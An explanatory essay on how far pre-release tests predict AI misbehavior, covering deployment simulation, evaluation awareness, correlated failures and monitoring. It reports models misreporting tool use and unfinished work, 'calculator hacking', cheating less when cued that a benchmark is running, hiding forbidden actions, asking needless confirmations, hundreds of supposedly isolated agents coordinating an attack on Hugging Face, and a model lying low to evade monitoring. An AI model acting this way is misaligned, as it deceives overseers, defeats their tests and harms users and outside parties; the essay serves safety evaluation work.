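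Follow-up questions are more useful when they ask about a fact the tester can check. For example, a tester can ask "Did you send the original label or one you wrote yourself?" and compare the agent's answer with the log. "Did you lie?" is less useful because what counts as a lie is open to disagreement.

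## What tests before release can and cannot predict

An agent that fails in 1 run in 100,000 will fail about 100 times a day if people use it for 10 million runs a day. A company that tests it in 10,000 runs before release has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Ruling out a rate that would cause one failure a day takes 30 million such runs, equal to three days of use.

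Companies release models after much smaller tests and treat good results as evidence that the model is safe to use. That inference needs five premises:

- The test scenarios resemble real use.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The runs are independent.
- The grader catches the failures.
- The test is large enough for the scale of use.

If all five hold, a clean test gives a trustworthy upper bound on the failure rate after release. Each is open to a serious objection.

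### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Testers usually write scenarios to provoke a failure they already have in mind. The results can show that a model is capable of that failure, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use, where most tasks are different. They also provide no evidence about failures that nobody thought of. The best way to address these limits is to take test inputs from real use.

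Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to forecast misbehavior rates that OpenAI has started to use. They picked random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to and including the user's message, and had a new model write the next response. An automated audit looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and model graders with fixed instructions counted the known kinds. The share of responses showing a given misbehavior serves as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders count misbehavior in real traffic to check the forecast.

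This method resamples from many prefixes drawn at random from real use, instead of one prefix from an incident, so it can also estimate how often a failure occurs overall.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments. It also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results are about chat.

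They tracked 20 behaviors, including disallowed content such as hate speech and misaligned behavior such as inventing a tool's output. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

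### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 behaviors, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
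| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It was best at forecasting the direction of large changes. For types of disallowed content whose measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got the direction right in 7 of the 13.

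The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. However, three of these concerned extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts had produced no failures with any model and so predicted no change. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance (8 and 9 of 14 correct).

Whether a behavior's rate will rise or fall is easier to forecast than the exact rate, because a consistent error cancels out when two models are compared using the same simulation. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted slightly more than half the measured rate of harassment. A developer who noticed this pattern could correct the next forecast.

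Across 60 combinations of behavior and model, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some behaviors are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

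In the registered comparison, the simulation was also no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, this split favors the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 there.

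Before release, a developer can see only which rates the simulation forecasts will change. In the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviors. The forecast had the direction of change right for five of the eight, and it was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was for four. This small sample suggests that a developer should investigate a forecast change before relying on it.

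OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2. At 10 million responses a day, that is about 3,500 cases instead of the predicted 170.

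Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated responses would have revealed it before release. Yet two models later, the same method's estimate of the behavior's rate was off by a factor of 21.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different requests, or because the simulation doesn't match the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. If R is the measured rate, S_new the simulated rate on those conversations and S_old the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, then

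R / S_old = (R / S_new) × (S_new / S_old).

The first factor on the right is the error from the simulated environment, and the second is the error from changed requests. The two can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5). The researchers suspect that the main problem was software that sampled responses differently from the real service, and they have since fixed it.

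Changes in what users ask for may be harder to deal with. Rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the system prompts during this time. Using more recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts, but conversations with earlier models can't show what people will ask once a model has a new tool or can do work that its predecessor couldn't.

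### Simulating an agent's tools

The forecasts cover one response at a time, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Testers often cannot rebuild everything those calls depend on, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another model write the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

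- the original session, so that identical commands could get identical results
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The original session also lets the simulator repeat real tool failures. This is useful because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior.

In a test of the simulation's realism, a GPT-5.4 model compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was also the agent, its simulated misbehavior rates were close to those in real sessions.

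This is good evidence that developers can simulate coding work, but a stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The simulation is also least reliable when the new agent departs from the original session, as it often will if it misbehaves in a new way, because the recorded results no longer help. The researchers used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's behavior inside OpenAI, but the study doesn't compare that forecast with what happened.

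### What outsiders can do

Outside testers don't have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for a close decision.

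Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For misaligned behavior, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on WildChat from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are for chat, and no public collection has yet passed a similar test for agents.

### When a model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. It threatens the premise that behavior is the same in tests and in use. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the test runs. If it misbehaves at rate r_1 when it recognizes a test and r_2 when it doesn't, the tester measures

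a × r_1 + (1 − a) × r_2.

If a model misbehaves in 1% of real runs but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 0.01%. A million test runs will produce about 100 failures and a 95% confidence interval of 0.008% to 0.012%, while the true rate is about 100 times higher. More runs will narrow the interval without moving it toward the true rate.

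Real conversations reduce this problem because they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured three kinds of awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
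| The reasoning considers how someone will oversee or score the work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Traditional tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The first row shows what the model could recognize when asked, not what it thought about while working.

Replaying conversations helps less with the most serious failures. Ordinary chats rarely offer a chance to attack a company or copy a model's weights, so testers have to invent those situations. One such test of Claude Haiku 4.5 used variants of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and murder. Anthropic left the full results out of its report on the model because the model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

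Results from a newer model give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. In an environment that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint that the tester cared about cheating. Since Fable 5.2 may have treated the environment as a test even without the line, its cheating rate in real use could be above 34%.

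The best reply to the objection is that awareness of being tested does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that describes its intended character, but a developer still has to measure whether the model does it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, but says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

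The true rate could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. If awareness prevented all misbehavior in the 43% and the other 57% are typical of real use, the true rate is about 1.75 times the measured rate (1/0.57). But the model may have recognized the scenarios with the strongest temptations. The remaining 57% would then be milder than real use, and the true rate would be higher still. Running each scenario with and without a cue, as peralice did, would give a developer some of the missing information.

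### Seven hundred agents in one attack

Most formulas for failure rates assume independent runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case where this assumption failed badly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a hacking test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

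A tester should treat these 700 failures in 1,200 runs as closer to a single observation of a group than to 1,200 independent observations. By the design-effect formula for repeated runs, even an intraclass correlation of 0.5 would make the 1,200 runs equivalent to only two independent ones.

When failures are dependent, a test with no failures can be almost worthless, even if the average failure rate is unchanged. Suppose the rate is again 1 in 100,000, with 10 million runs a day. If failures are independent, about 100 will occur each day, usually between 80 and 120. If they come only in groups of 700, there will be one such incident a week on average, and most days will have no failures.

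At an average rate of one failure per 100,000 runs, a pre-release test of a million runs should produce ten failures. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 20,000. If they occur in incidents of 700 failures each, the chance of seeing none is 98.6%, because the test is expected to contain only 0.014 incidents.

Better isolation would probably restore independence for many chat products, but OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents too. Where agents share a network, files or a software repository, the developer can treat the whole group as one run and test many groups. Showing that fewer than 1% of groups end in an attack takes about 300 groups without an attack, or 360,000 agents in groups of 1,200.

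### Failures the grader misses twice

OpenAI's checks after release use the same graders as its forecasts. If a grader misses 90% of some kind of lie both times, the forecast rate and the rate measured after release can match perfectly even though each is a tenth of the true rate. A successful forecast is therefore evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is accurate.

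This is particularly worrying for deception. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on the model's reasoning to judge its intent, and future models may reason less openly or skip important steps. Pre-release audits can miss misalignment even when developers look hard for it, as Anthropic's did with the behavior behind its hacking incidents.

False flags also distort rates this low. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 50,000 clean responses adds 2 per 100,000 to every rate. That error is small compared with the rate of lying about tools, 206.8 per 100,000, but it would account for nearly all of GPT-5.4's measured rate of stated evaluation awareness, 2.2 per 100,000.

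OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports. The best further check is one that doesn't depend on the graders, such as human review or user reports.

### What an audit of 700,000 conversations rules out

Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misalignment in real GPT-5.4 traffic and found none. They had calculated in advance that the audit would reliably find a new behavior only if its rate was at least about 0.003% (2.86 per 100,000).

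With 700,000 conversations, a behavior at that rate should appear 20 times on average. By the rule of three, an average of three appearances is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the researchers assumed that the audit might overlook a behavior with fewer than ten appearances, which raises the required average to 15.7. They also wanted a 95% chance of catching every new behavior if there were as many as ten, which raises the required average to 20.

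The threshold depends on the assumption that the audit catches every behavior that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common. If the audit needed 20 appearances to catch a behavior, the threshold would be about 0.005%. Even a behavior with a rate just below 0.003% could occur about 280 times in 10 million responses a day.

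That audit took place after release. OpenAI says it can't expect its simulations before release to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that rate would still occur 50 times a day at the same scale. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts could extend the range, but neither yet works well for long agent runs, and neither helps if a failure depends on a new tool that doesn't appear in any old conversation.

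### Rare events in system cards

A *system card* is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that earlier versions had sometimes taken actions they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its own answer shouldn't look too accurate.

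Anthropic put the rate of such cases at under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. In automated monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, the company found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and none with the final version. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators and were measured differently. The company warned that the rate might be higher in other kinds of use.

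A figure like "under 0.001%" may describe only the cases someone found, in which case it is not an upper bound on the true rate. Suppose a developer finds three cases in 400,000 interactions. The observed rate is 0.00075%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends to 0.0022%. If monitoring catches only 60% of cases, the upper end rises to 0.0037%. Readers can calculate this only if the developer publishes the number of interactions and the share of cases that monitoring catches.

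Verbal labels are even harder to use. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes some problems from internal use as "rare" or "very rare". It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. The change was reasonable, because the incidents had shown that Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker than the company had thought.

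Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds a broader argument from eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Separate claims are more useful than a single percentage because a critic can dispute a particular one. The report also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

But a developer also needs to say what evidence would change its decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the newest model's misalignment risk is low, but criticizes the section on biological threats. The scores rose again without crossing Anthropic's threshold, and Mowshowitz wants to know how high they would have had to be to cross it. The same question applies to misbehavior rates. OpenAI's numerical forecasts make it easier to hold a company accountable, because the measured rate can show that they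 were wrong.

### What a release decision could use

A developer could begin by publishing an upper bound for each serious behavior and the figures behind it. For example, it might report no deleted data in 300,000 runs drawn from recent use, with a grader that catches 60% of planted cases. Allowing for missed cases, the upper bound is 1.7 deletions per 100,000 runs. The people making the decision need to see that this could mean as many as 170 deletions a day at 10 million runs a day.

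Evaluators then have to weigh the bound against the severity of the failure. Suppose that in 100,000 runs an agent overstates its work 250 times, at a cost of $2 each time, and never deletes a database. Overstated work costs half a cent per run on average. If a deletion costs $50,000, the upper bound of 3 per 100,000 allows an average loss of $1.50 per run, which is 300 times as much, so deletions could matter far more than overstated work even though nobody has seen one. Bringing that bound down to half a cent per run would take 30 million runs without a deletion.

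Safeguards can reduce this risk without changing the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an agent attempts a harmful action in 1 run in 100,000 and a permission check blocks 99% of attempts, 10 million daily runs will lead to an average of one success a day instead of 100. The developer can also test the check with thousands of staged attempts, which is much easier than waiting for rare natural ones. But staged attempts may be easier to block than those of a model trying to avoid the check.

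A staged release limits the damage while the developer collects more evidence. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its own staff first and then to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company gave Fable 5 to all users in June, with safeguards that passed requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division, with access to Mythos by application.

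The division between Fable and Mythos is mainly a defense against misuse. It doesn't show how often the model misbehaves on harmless requests, and Fable reaches a huge number of users at once. To limit intermittent failures, a developer would have to increase the number of runs in steps, checking the results before each one.

By the rule of three, after N clean runs the next gN runs could still contain up to 3g failures on average. A second stage ten times as large as the first could therefore contain up to 30 failures on average, whether the first had a thousand runs or a million. This may be acceptable if the company can repair the failures. If one failure would be a catastrophe, a clean first stage isn't enough to justify even a second stage of the same size, and the company needs other evidence, such as evidence that its safeguards work even when the model misbehaves. The estimate also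 holds only if the early users resemble the later ones. A company's own engineers may give an agent clearer instructions than the public does.

Monitoring after release can correct a bad forecast quickly if the behavior is common enough. OpenAI's forecast implied about two cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, while the real rate implied 35. At 10 million responses a day, a model produces 100,000 in under 15 minutes, so a developer that graded all of them would soon notice the difference. The developer could decide in advance to return users to the old model if it found, for example, ten cases.

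Rarer failures take longer to notice. If an agent runs 10 million times a day and fails in 1 run in 100,000, a monitor that reads 1% of runs and catches half the failures in them will find one failure every two days on average. In that time, about 200 failures will have happened. Reading every run would reveal about 50 failures a day, but neither kind of monitoring can undo a deletion.

Monitoring is weakest against a model that is trying not to get caught. In its April assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that such a model might do nothing wrong for months after release, or act only in ways that nobody notices, so a clean record would not prove it was safe. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 because it thought they could not hide such a strategy without slipping up earlier, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.
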